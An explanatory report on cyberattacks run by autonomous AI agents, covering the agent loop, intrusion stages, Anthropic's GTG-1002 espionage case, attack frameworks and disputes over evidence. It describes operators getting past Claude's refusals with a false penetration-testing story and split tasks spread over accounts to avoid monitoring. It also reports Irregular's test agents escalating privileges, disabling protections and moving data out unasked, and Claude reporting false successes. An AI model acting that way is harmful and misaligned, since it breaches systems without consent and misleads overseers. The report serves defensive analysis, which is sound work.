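# Cyberattacks carried out by autonomous AI agents: observed cases, coordination between agents, threat models and detection

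## What makes a cyberattack autonomous

An autonomous cyberattack is an intrusion in which software, rather than a person, chooses the steps. An intrusion here means unauthorised access to a computer system, from first entry to taking data or control. Self-spreading worms and scanning tools have attacked computers unattended for decades, but they follow steps a programmer wrote in advance. The newer attacks come from AI agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools so that they choose and carry out successive actions towards a goal.

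Reports of autonomous cyberattacks are hard to compare because "autonomous" can refer to how an attack's aim, target or steps were chosen, or to the absence of anyone who could have stopped it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on AI risks, stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an end-to-end cyberattack in the real world. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no operator typing commands, as Werner notes in *When the attacker has no human left to catch*. In November, Google's threat analysts said that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

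### The agent loop

A language model takes in and produces only text, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to act on a network. The harness gives the model a goal, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a network scanner, a web browser and a command line. The model responds with a request to use one of them. The harness runs that tool, adds the result to a running record and sends the record back to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. This cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished, the harness reaches a limit, or a person intervenes. Kumari, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, describes the same cycle in Cairn, a publicly available attack framework whose agents observe an environment, assess what they have found, decide what to do next and do it.

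In an invented example, an attacker wants the customer list of Larkfield Freight, a haulage firm with a public booking site. A fixed script tries known flaws against the site one by one. If the site returns an error that the script's author did not foresee, the script records a failure and tries the next flaw. A chatbot can explain the error, but the attacker has to paste it in, read the answer and type the next command. In an agent's loop, the error becomes the next input, and the agent infers from it which software the site runs and switches to a suitable tool. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in attack and defence, similarly distinguishes older security automation, which mostly runs predefined workflows that people must update by hand, from agents, which revise their actions as results come in.

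Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) documents two real cases that fall just short of autonomous attacks by an agent. In the first, a suspected China-linked group asked Google's Gemini model for help with successive stages of an intrusion, including how to move around inside a victim's network. Gemini supplied advice and commands, but people had to act on them. In the second, the Russian state-backed group APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware sent prewritten requests to a language model, which returned one-line commands that the malware ran without human review. According to Google, the output went to a server the attackers controlled and not back to the model, so the model could not adjust its commands in response to the results.

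Feedback matters most in long attacks. If an attack takes twenty steps, each step works 95% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, the attack succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). An agent's chances improve if it can detect a failed step and find another way, and fall if it loses track of its progress. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that autonomous attacks remained limited because agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help.

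A good harness can make up for some of this, for instance by keeping the record of an operation outside the model. Investigators may also learn more from the harness than from a list of techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity. The actor with the highest risk score, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. The group stood out for the software it had built around the model to chain those techniques into one operation.

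### The stages of an intrusion

Security analysts break an intrusion into stages. ATT&CK, a commonly used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, has 14 headings, but six broader stages cover most of what would happen to Larkfield.

The attacker starts with *reconnaissance*, finding out which of Larkfield's machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. The attacker then gains *entry*, perhaps through a known flaw in an old program on the booking site or a driver's leaked password. This gives the attacker the rights of a web server or a driver, which allow access to very little. The next step is therefore *privilege escalation*, which means gaining stronger rights, usually an administrator's, through another flaw or a carelessly stored credential (a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system).

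With those rights the attacker can begin *lateral movement*, moving from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation. At Larkfield the attacker might go from the web server to the file server, then to a finance clerk's account, and then to the billing database. The next step is *collection*, in which the attacker searches whatever is now within reach and sets aside what is worth taking. The last step is the *removal of data*, which specialists call exfiltration. At Larkfield, the attacker would send the customer list to a machine outside the company.

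In real intrusions, attackers repeat their reconnaissance from inside the network each time they gain access to a new machine. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, has mapped one agent-run campaign onto it. The entry includes scanning from outside the victims' networks, mapping services within them, and creating an extra account to keep access.

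Anyone who calls an attack autonomous should specify which stages were autonomous. The framework in Google's November finding, exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw the update fixed, then drafts and launches an attack on it. At Larkfield, that would cover entry. For the later stages, Help Net Security mentions scripts on the same server, which differ from an agent deciding what to do once inside. The phrase "first autonomous AI cyberattack" in the headline of Kumari's article overstates the finding.

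Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues examined, which run from March 2025 to March 2026, 69% used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, a later stage of an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, finds that AI directly executed or orchestrated the operation in a majority of its cyber cases. These findings are compatible because the samples differ. Anthropic picked its cases because they were the most notable it had found, and says that they are not typical misuse. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, though still only of those that left enough detail to classify. Together, the data show that the typical attacker used a model to prepare, while a smaller and more dangerous group let it act inside the victim's network.

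ATT&CK is of limited help in identifying autonomous attacks because it has no entry for an agent that links stages together or changes course without human direction. Guru and colleagues could map all 13,873 of their observations onto it, but an attack on Larkfield by a person typing commands could produce the same list of techniques as one run by an agent.

### Four questions in one word

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of user involvement, and distinguishes it from capability, which is how well the agent performs. An agent that performs poorly but runs all night unattended is therefore much more autonomous than a highly capable one that asks permission before every command.

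Several papers rate autonomy on a single scale. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the scale used for self-driving cars and proposes six levels, from no tools at Level 0 to an AI that handles every security task unaided at Level 5. But a single number has to cover several things, including whether humans approve the agent's actions, who chooses the target and whether the attack can harm anyone. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 offensive systems at its Level 3 and finds that such systems largely run without human approval. However, these agents often work inside sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them from other systems, where an unapproved attack harms nobody and a researcher has already chosen the target. Level 3 also means different things on different scales. In *CAI Fluency* (2025), which uses the six-level scale, it is only "Semi-Automated".

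It is more informative to ask four things separately.

- Who sets the goal? A person may have typed "get Larkfield's customer list". An agent with some quite different job may also have come to treat the list as a means of finishing it.
- Who picks the target? The instruction may name Larkfield, or it may say "any haulage firm with this flaw" and leave the agent to find one.
- Who chooses the steps? This is the part that the agent loop takes over: which tool to use, in what order, and what to do when something fails.
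- Who approves the risky steps? A human decision point is a moment in an operation at which a person chooses, approves or stops a step, such as the first use of a stolen password.

Attacks differ in how much people delegate to agents. In most of the cyber operations in its 2026 report, Anthropic found that agents carried out reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft while people set the targets and reviewed the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a design that delegates more. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured the instructions of an agent whose human operator supplies a goal. The agent then scans for victims itself and may take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

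Headlines often conflate two of these answers, how much of the work AI did and whether people approved its actions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign, but people approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. If the operators had refused the first of these, the agents would have identified weaknesses without exploiting them. PROMPTSTEAL is the reverse case. Nobody approved its commands before they ran, but the model contributed only a few lines and people had settled everything else in advance.

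The percentage also depends on what one counts. Reading a summary and typing "yes" takes a few minutes out of several hours, but the whole attack can depend on that decision.

### Three situations

The question of who set the goal also separates three situations that reports of "AI attacks" often mix.

In the most common one, a person intends the attack and uses agents to carry it out, though the person may do little during the intrusion. The espionage and extortion cases in Anthropic's reports are examples. *Reuters* (2026), a HuffPost Greece article relaying the news agency's report, describes another, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into those of over 100 companies.

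A developer's agents can also attack without anyone intending it. This has happened outside the laboratory, at Hugging Face. TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'* describes a milder case from a test by the security laboratory Irregular, which gave agents ordinary office tasks in a simulated company, such as looking up documents on an internal wiki, looking after backups and drafting social media posts. The instructions did not mention hacking, but in several runs the agents searched for vulnerabilities, gave themselves higher privileges, disabled protections and moved sensitive information out. Many of the prompts urged the agents to persist when they met errors, and the agents had tools for running code. The test therefore shows that agents can behave this way when they are pushed to finish a task and have the tools to do so, but not how often this would happen in ordinary offices.

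Finally, agents might pursue an attack as a goal of their own that serves no task a person gave them. This is a hypothesis. Both at Hugging Face and in Irregular's simulation, the agents broke in while working on a task someone had set them. An agent's behaviour alone would often not show whether it had such a goal, since hiding itself or keeping its access may help with its assigned task. Better evidence would be an attack that continued after the task had ended or made the assigned result worse.

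### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody sees the whole of an agent-run intrusion. What an investigator can say about the four questions depends on which records survive.

The AI provider's logs record the requests sent to the model and the model's answers. They are the best source on whether a person or the model chose the steps, and they can also expose the attacker. Google learned the address of an Iranian group's control server, and an encryption key, because someone in the group pasted a script into Gemini when asking for help with it. But a provider's logs cover only its own models, a limit Anthropic acknowledges for its GTG-1002 investigation. Anthropic also says that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so a success recorded in the log may be false. Attackers also steal the keys that customers use to pay for AI services, and the log then points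 to the customer. Anthropic reports that one month-long campaign against European political organisations ran entirely on stolen keys. If attackers run a model on their own hardware, no provider has a log.

Larkfield's logs would establish which accounts logged in, which tables the attacker queried and how much data left the network. They would be much weaker evidence of who or what was making the decisions. Several operations a second rule out a person typing each command, but a conventional script can be just as fast, and the victim's logs wouldn't show an approval that an operator typed on his own machine.

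Investigators sometimes obtain an attacker's server, either by seizing it or because its owner left it open to the internet. The exploit_agent server held the framework, stolen data and a configuration file with comments in Russian. This proves that the tool existed and that its operator had victims, but it doesn't connect the tool to the victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gave no number of victims, did not name the operator and did not establish that an exploit written by the framework led to the theft. The evidence is weaker for the agent that Symantec found. The researchers captured it with a honeypot, a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service, and the decoy ran none of the attacker's tools. The figure of 100,000 unapproved actions therefore comes from the agent's design, and nobody has observed the agent taking them.

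Investigators can learn more from an exposed server while it is still in use. Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge could follow the Chinese-speaking hacker's agents in real time because the hacker's Cairn platform was open to the internet. According to HuffPost Greece, two of the victims reported limited effects. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack had touched only a secondary page with user manuals, and the machinery maker Deere said it had found no sign of access to sensitive information.

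Agent transcripts are the harness's record of the loop: the instructions, the model's messages, and each tool use and its result. Investigators can answer all four questions from complete transcripts. Of these records, only transcripts are likely to show whether an agent had a reason for attacking that nobody gave it. But whoever ran the agents usually holds the transcripts, and in an accidental attack that is the developer whose conduct is in question. The model's written reasoning is itself output, so investigators also need to check it against what the tools did.

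## How people direct agents in an intrusion

GTG-1002's espionage campaign is the best-known case of people directing agents through real intrusions. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days investigating its extent and banning the accounts involved, and published its findings on 13 November. The operators had used Claude to target about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions and named no victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* says at least 30 organisations were breached, but that was roughly the number targeted.

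Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave the reasons at a congressional hearing in December 2025, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The operators reached Claude through a network built to hide them, and Anthropic found technical evidence in that network. Their targets matched China's known targets, and they worked Chinese office hours, breaking for lunch and taking national holidays off. The office hours are weak evidence, since other places share China's time zone and an impostor could copy the pattern. The network evidence could be much stronger, but Anthropic hasn't published it. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to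 *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. MITRE is more cautious, describing a "likely China nexus".

### What people built first

People had to build the harness before Claude could attack anything. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the harness was the hardest part of the system to build and took the most human work. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

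The harness ran Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code. The operators connected it to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model call outside tools. According to Anthropic, separate servers gave Claude a machine to run commands on, a web browser, code-analysis tools and a way to confirm that an attack would work. Most of the tools were free, standard ones that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and the operators' own programming went into connecting them.

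The framework also tracked the state of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions. Claude could therefore resume an attack days later without a person having to explain what had happened.

### From a target to stolen data

People chose the targets. They also gave Claude a false account of the work, because its training would otherwise have led it to refuse. Claude did very little at this stage.

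Claude then carried out reconnaissance against several targets at once, keeping a separate record for each. It catalogued their systems, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses. At one organisation the group broke into, Claude also mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems without step-by-step guidance. A person reviewed its findings, and Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not start testing a target's systems for ways in until an operator had read its list of them.

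The next stage was to find a flaw and prove that it was usable. In an example from Anthropic, Claude found a weakness in a target's server, researched it, wrote an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), tested whether it would work and wrote a report. An operator read the report and approved the attack. Claude then used the exploit to enter the network and began listing the services inside. Claude's part took one to four hours and the operator's took two to ten minutes. Claude had already probed the target's server to see whether the flaw was real before the operator approved the attack, so the approval marked the change from testing a way in to using it.

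Once inside, Claude collected passwords, certificates and other credentials and tried them on internal systems to work out which systems each one opened. This let it move laterally through the network. Anthropic describes human control of this stage in two different ways. It writes in its overview that operators authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, but in its description of the stage it writes that they reviewed the credentials and authorised access only to particularly sensitive systems. If the second description is right, Claude could enter many ordinary systems without human approval.

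Claude had the most freedom when collecting data. In Anthropic's example, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, worked out its structure, extracted account details and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords), and created an extra account so that the group could return. It then downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours, after which an operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what the group would take from the network. By then Claude had already created the extra account and copied the data, so refusing approval would only have limited what left the network.

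Throughout the campaign, Claude kept written records of the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the methods that had worked. One operator could use the records to take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Anthropic's account of who did what does not cover those teams' work.

### How often people decided

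In its summary of the operation, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6" human decision points per hacking campaign. It does not define "campaign", which could mean the whole operation or the attack on one organisation. The second is more likely, because Anthropic's full report uses the word for the separate attacks that Claude ran in parallel. Thirty complete attacks would then have involved 120 to 180 decisions, but most attempts failed and many probably ended before the later approvals.

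Between those decisions Claude worked quickly, making thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day, so articles that use the original figure overstate the speed by a factor of hundreds or more. Even the corrected rate doesn't show how fast any single agent worked, because the operators ran many instances at once.

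Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attack still "fundamentally required" a human operator at several points. Anthropic's evidence shows that the operators gave approvals, but not what would have happened without them. The operators may have kept this step because Claude's results were unreliable, in which case a better model could make it unnecessary. They may also have wanted to decide for themselves which systems were worth the risk of discovery, and an espionage service would have reason to keep that control however good the model became.

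An earlier case shows a different division of work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, covers GTG-2002, a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude helped decide how to enter networks, which data to take and how much money to demand, with ransoms ranging from $75,000 to $500,000. In November, Anthropic contrasted this case with GTG-1002 and wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in GTG-2002. But in August, Klein had said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's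 *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Both descriptions can be partly right, because GTG-2002 left more of the strategy to Claude, including the ransom amounts, while GTG-1002's operators made the main decisions themselves and handed over longer stretches of technical work.

### Why the tasks looked innocent

GTG-1002 got Claude to take part by giving it a cover story and small tasks. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Such firms break into networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, so their work involves many of the same actions as a real attack. The difference is the owner's consent, which a model usually can't verify from the text it receives.

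Splitting the work made the cover story easier to believe. If the target were Larkfield Freight, one instance of Claude might list the services on its web server, another might check whether a login works, and another might sort a table of customer records. A tester hired by Larkfield could reasonably ask for any of these. The theft becomes obvious only when someone sees the tasks together and knows that Larkfield never agreed to them. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that GTG-1002 also spread its work over many accounts, so each account showed Anthropic only part of the operation.

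Anthropic's accounts differ on who split the attacks into small tasks. Its summary says the operators did, and MITRE repeats this. The full report says Claude itself divided each attack into tasks for other instances of Claude. People may have designed the method and left Claude to apply it. In that case, at least one instance probably saw more of the plan than the others, and the operators had to rely more on the cover story to persuade it. This would make the deception more worrying, because developers could not prevent it just by showing the model more of the job.

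The deception failed when Anthropic's monitoring flagged the operation's sustained activity, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

### False successes

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. According to Anthropic, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham said it sometimes reported success when it had failed. Anthropic hasn't published how often any of this happened.

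These errors are a particular problem when agents work in a chain. Suppose one agent wrongly reports that it has found a working administrator password for Larkfield's billing database. The framework records this as a success, and the next agent plans its work around access it doesn't have. That agent may notice the error when the login fails. If the first agent instead reports a document as secret when it is available on the company's website, the error is harder to notice, because the document is real and only the claim about its value is false.

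The operators therefore had to check results as well as approve risky actions. Someone can approve an attack in seconds, but checking whether a report is true may require technical skill and access to the underlying records. Graham said that the checking took up operators' time and made the operation less effective. It's not clear whether Anthropic's examples include that time. If they do, an operator who spent five minutes on the results of several hours' work was probably relying heavily on Claude's summary.

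Anthropic considers this unreliability still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it matters less to a group that tries 30 organisations and needs only a few successes. Such a group can accept many false leads, as long as checking them takes less work than conducting the attacks by hand.

### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic says it based its estimate of AI's share of the work on the operation's pace, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It hasn't published the underlying counts or explained how it combined them. Its descriptions of what the percentage measures also vary. In the full report, it says Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" and people supplied 10 to 20% of the "total effort". In the summary, it says Claude performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security both that Claude automated 80 to 90% of the campaign's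 tasks and that it automated 80 to 90% of the work people previously had to do.

These descriptions would produce different numbers. Anthropic's two worked examples, the break-in and the database theft, allow a rough comparison:

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Actions listed for Claude | Actions listed for the operator | Claude's share of listed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 14 | 2 | 88% |
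| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 9 | 2 | 82% |

If the short times are paired with each other, and the long times likewise, Claude accounts for 95 to 97% of the time. It accounts for 82 to 88% of the listed actions, which falls inside Anthropic's range. The published figure therefore looks more like a count of tasks than a measure of time, which fits one of Graham's descriptions. Anthropic has not confirmed that it counted this way, and two illustrative examples could match the range by chance.

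In a tally of tasks, a routine scan counts as much as approving an attack. The tally also leaves out the work of building the framework, which Klein considered the most demanding part. The teams that later received access from GTG-1002 may have added much more human work.

The figure also doesn't measure how much difference the model made. Ordinary scanners and scripts have long done most of the repetitive work in an attack. CyberScoop reports that Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. To answer that, someone would have to compare the campaign with one run by similar operators using the same tools without Claude.

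Graham, of Anthropic, gave a preliminary estimate that Claude allowed one operator to do the work of a ten-person team. This is more useful than the percentage because it describes how much an attacker gains, but Anthropic has not explained how it chose the number ten.

Public descriptions of the campaign were inconsistent. Anthropic's summary called it a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention", while Klein told CyberScoop that it was not fully automatic. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described the campaign in its headline as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the evidence better than Anthropic's phrase.

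### The dispute over the evidence

The most practical criticism was that Anthropic gave other organisations almost nothing to search for. Security reports usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, which defenders can look for in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none. A security specialist writing as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, objected more broadly that outsiders could verify very little of the account and that Anthropic had not even named the tools involved. The Stack contrasted this with the security firm Volexity, which had published indicators a month earlier in its report on another suspected China-linked group that used language models.

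Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the general public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other AI developers. This partly answers the criticism, because the recipients could protect themselves, but organisations without such agreements could not, and independent researchers still could not check the main claims. Easterly credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but wanted to see examples of the prompts, code and failures, and to know how often people had to step in. Those details would have helped settle the argument over autonomy much more than a list of server addresses would.

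Some critics distrusted Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in how people interpret the case. It sells AI for cyber defence, and Graham used his testimony to argue for more government testing of models and for keeping advanced chips from China. Meta also had an interest, since it competed with Anthropic and released open models, but neither interest shows who is right. Anthropic's account includes embarrassing facts, such as how easily a false story deceived its model, which make it less likely that the company invented the whole case. They are weaker evidence against a flattering or dramatic emphasis, such as putting "80 to 90%" ahead of the small number of successful intrusions.

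There was little disagreement about the tools. Beaumont said the techniques were "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic had reported that the group relied mainly on open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. People disagreed about what followed from this. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, said the attacks themselves were trivial and the novelty was how much AI had coordinated them. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, saw the campaign as advanced automation under human direction and thought existing scripts could achieve similar efficiency.

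Beaumont's point matters most to a defender. If an agent uses familiar techniques, Larkfield's existing defences have a reasonable chance of stopping it. Most of GTG-1002's attempts failed, which is consistent with that. Wilkes's point matters more for estimating how many attacks to expect. Familiar techniques become more dangerous when one operator can try them on many organisations at once and an agent can adapt them to each network. Mitrokotsa's comparison is harder to assess without the transcripts, which would show how often Claude got past something that would have stopped a script.

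Others wondered why a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when the company could watch what it did. Graham's explanation is that the attackers probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the group wanted Anthropic to notice, as a message to Washington. But the group hid its network connections and divided its work among many accounts, which suggests it was trying to avoid attention.

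MITRE later added the campaign to ATT&CK. The entry lists 26 techniques and variants, the kind of mapping that djnn had found missing. It also records that an operator reviewed and approved Claude's summary before the group removed data, a human decision that a list of techniques would normally omit. Defenders can use the entry to compare the campaign with others, but it does not independently confirm Anthropic's account, because MITRE's descriptions follow that account closely and add no victims or technical traces.

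In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state groups to lone criminals. If so, GTG-1002 was an early example of a common practice. The finding makes the pattern more plausible, but it also comes from Anthropic's own investigations and doesn't settle how much of the GTG-1002 campaign Claude carried out.

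## How attack frameworks divide work among agents

A multi-agent framework is software that gives several agents separate roles and passes results between them. GTG-1002's operators had to build their own before they could use Claude in attacks, but by the autumn of 2026 attackers could download one. The best-known frameworks are open-source tools for penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that GTG-1002 claimed to be doing.

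### Planners, workers and shared boards

In a planner-and-worker framework, a person gives a target and an objective to a planner agent, which breaks the objective into tasks and assigns them to worker agents. ARTEX is the most widely reported of these tools. According to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, its workers usually start by checking a website for exposed files and weaknesses, then probe its login system and look for ways to reach restricted data.

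At Larkfield Freight, the planner might assign one worker to list the software on the booking site. The worker reports an old booking program, and the planner passes its name and version to a second worker, which looks for known flaws. If the second worker finds one, a third tries to exploit it. If that works, a fourth searches the web server for credentials.

Dividing the work lets each worker start with a short brief instead of a long record full of old scan results, where a model can more easily miss the important parts. Several workers can also run at once, and the operator can pay for an expensive model to plan and a cheap one to scan. Each worker sees only a fragment of the attack. GTG-1002 relied on such fragments to make its requests look innocent, and a planner produces them automatically when it assigns tasks.

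Cairn's agents coordinate through a shared notice board, according to ynet's *גוגל*, a Hebrew-language report on Google's findings. In a design like this, an agent posts what it has found and other agents act on it, so no single planner has to relay everything. Cairn's developers designed the board in advance, whereas OpenAI's test agents improvised theirs during the Hugging Face attack. CyberStrikeAI connects language models to more than 100 ready-made attack tools, and HexStrike AI runs more than 12 sub-agents in parallel across 150 tools. These tool counts don't measure how well a framework's agents choose among the tools.

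### Where the chain breaks

GTG-1002's operators could catch some of Claude's false claims before acting on them. But if no human reads what one agent passes to another, the designer has to build in a check for false claims.

Even a fairly accurate agent can pass on mostly false findings. Suppose a scanning agent checks 1,000 websites, of which 10 have a particular flaw. It finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The next agent receives about 59 targets, and about 85% of them don't have the flaw.

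The easiest remedy is to attack all 59 sites, because an exploit either opens a site or fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* lists the ability to run an attack, read the result and adjust among those that the main frameworks share. The attacker loses little by trying, but leaves records of about 50 failed break-ins in other companies' logs.

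Models produce many exploits that fail. After the developers of PHP, a common web programming language, released two fixes on 21 October 2026, hundreds of non-working exploits for the flaws appeared online. According to Help Net Security, Google's analysts described them as LLM-generated, and security staff had to check each one. An attack framework can run exploits itself and discard those that fail.

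Testing doesn't catch every error. For example, a password that logs in to an account on a decoy server passes the test, and the agents keep working inside the decoy.

Agents can also duplicate one another's work. Two workers that try the same stolen password on the same Larkfield account waste effort, and their combined attempts may lock the account. A shared board reduces this problem if agents use it to record what they have already tried.

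An agent loses context when it summarises its work for another. For example, a worker might find a finance clerk's password that works only from Larkfield's office network, but report just "clerk's password found". The next worker tries the password from outside, sees it fail and discards it, even though it is valid. Longer reports would prevent this, but would also bring back the crowded record that dividing the work was supposed to avoid.

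Chains of agents therefore suit work that has many targets and produces results software can check. Stealing credentials is one example, because an agent can find out in seconds whether a password or key works.

### A campaign built and run in under six hours

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published such a case in September 2026, which Mandiant, Google's incident-response division, had investigated in the second quarter of the year. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker, suspected to be financially motivated, who compromised an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up a multi-agent framework there. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. The agents took thousands of third-party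 credentials.

According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, the instructions were text files written in advance that served as playbooks for different parts of the campaign. The agents followed them as they scanned for vulnerable systems, collected credentials, fixed technical faults and took steps to avoid blocks. GTIG wrote that they did this without manual intervention. Their traffic came from the compromised organisation's own addresses, so it looked to the next victims like it came from a legitimate business.

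Most strikingly, a chatbot helped to produce a working harness within the same six hours as the theft, although Klein considered the harness the hardest part of GTG-1002's system. The six-hour figure may understate the time the attack took, because the attacker may have written the playbooks beforehand and the figure may leave out the original break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says AI agents compromised the cloud system too, but Biometric Update says the attacker deployed the framework only after gaining access.

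This is one of the better-supported cases, because Mandiant investigated an actual intrusion rather than inferring one from an attacker's files. The "thousands" are stolen credentials, however, which are only a possible way into a system, so the number of organisations that lost something more could be much smaller.

GTIG's September findings also included an exposed server, which GTIG presents as separate from the six-hour campaign. The server ran a system called Recon and held instruction files and stored memory for agents. Soon after GTIG noticed it, the server became a working dashboard that sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. The files show what the operator wanted agents to do, but agents may not have stolen all the secrets, since an operator can also buy credentials or collect them with ordinary malware.

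### What Google found on the exploit_agent server

GTIG's next report, published on 16 November 2026, described exploit_agent, a multi-agent framework that analysts had found on another exposed server. The framework was connected to several commercial models and to others that ran locally.

The framework starts from a security update. When a software company fixes a flaw, the difference between the old code and the new shows roughly where the flaw was. An attacker who understands that difference can target anyone who hasn't installed the update. If the maker of Larkfield's booking program publishes a fix on Monday and Larkfield plans to install it on Friday, the attacker has four days. Skilled people have long worked out attacks from updates by hand, and exploit_agent automates the process.

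The "discovery" in many headlines is therefore of a flaw that the software's maker had already found and fixed. NDTV makes this point, but Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) says the system "independently discovered" vulnerabilities. News reports also mention GTIG's count of zero-day exploits, which rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. A tool that needs a fix to start from can't explain that rise, because zero-day exploits use flaws before any fix exists.

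Google's evidence supports some parts of its account much better than others. Its analysts had the framework itself, so they could establish what it was built to do. Besides the framework and the stolen data, the server held scripts that explored internal networks, guessed passwords and installed webshells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. Some scripts removed webshells left by other attackers, so the operator evidently expected to reach servers that others had already broken into.

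Evidence of the operator's intentions comes from files and traffic. A Russian comment in a configuration file labelled the keys for the AI models as for "auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The word "pilot" suggests a trial. Data about the targets pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

It is less certain whether exploit_agent itself broke into any of them. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, said it did. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, she called the case the first GTIG had identified in which an attacker used language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more narrowly, as "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in".

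Google has not named a victim or linked any particular exploit to the stolen data. The operator could have taken the data with the password-guessing scripts while still testing exploit_agent. Logs that matched one of the framework's exploits to the time and place of a theft would show that the exploit was used to take the data.

### The frameworks that anyone can download

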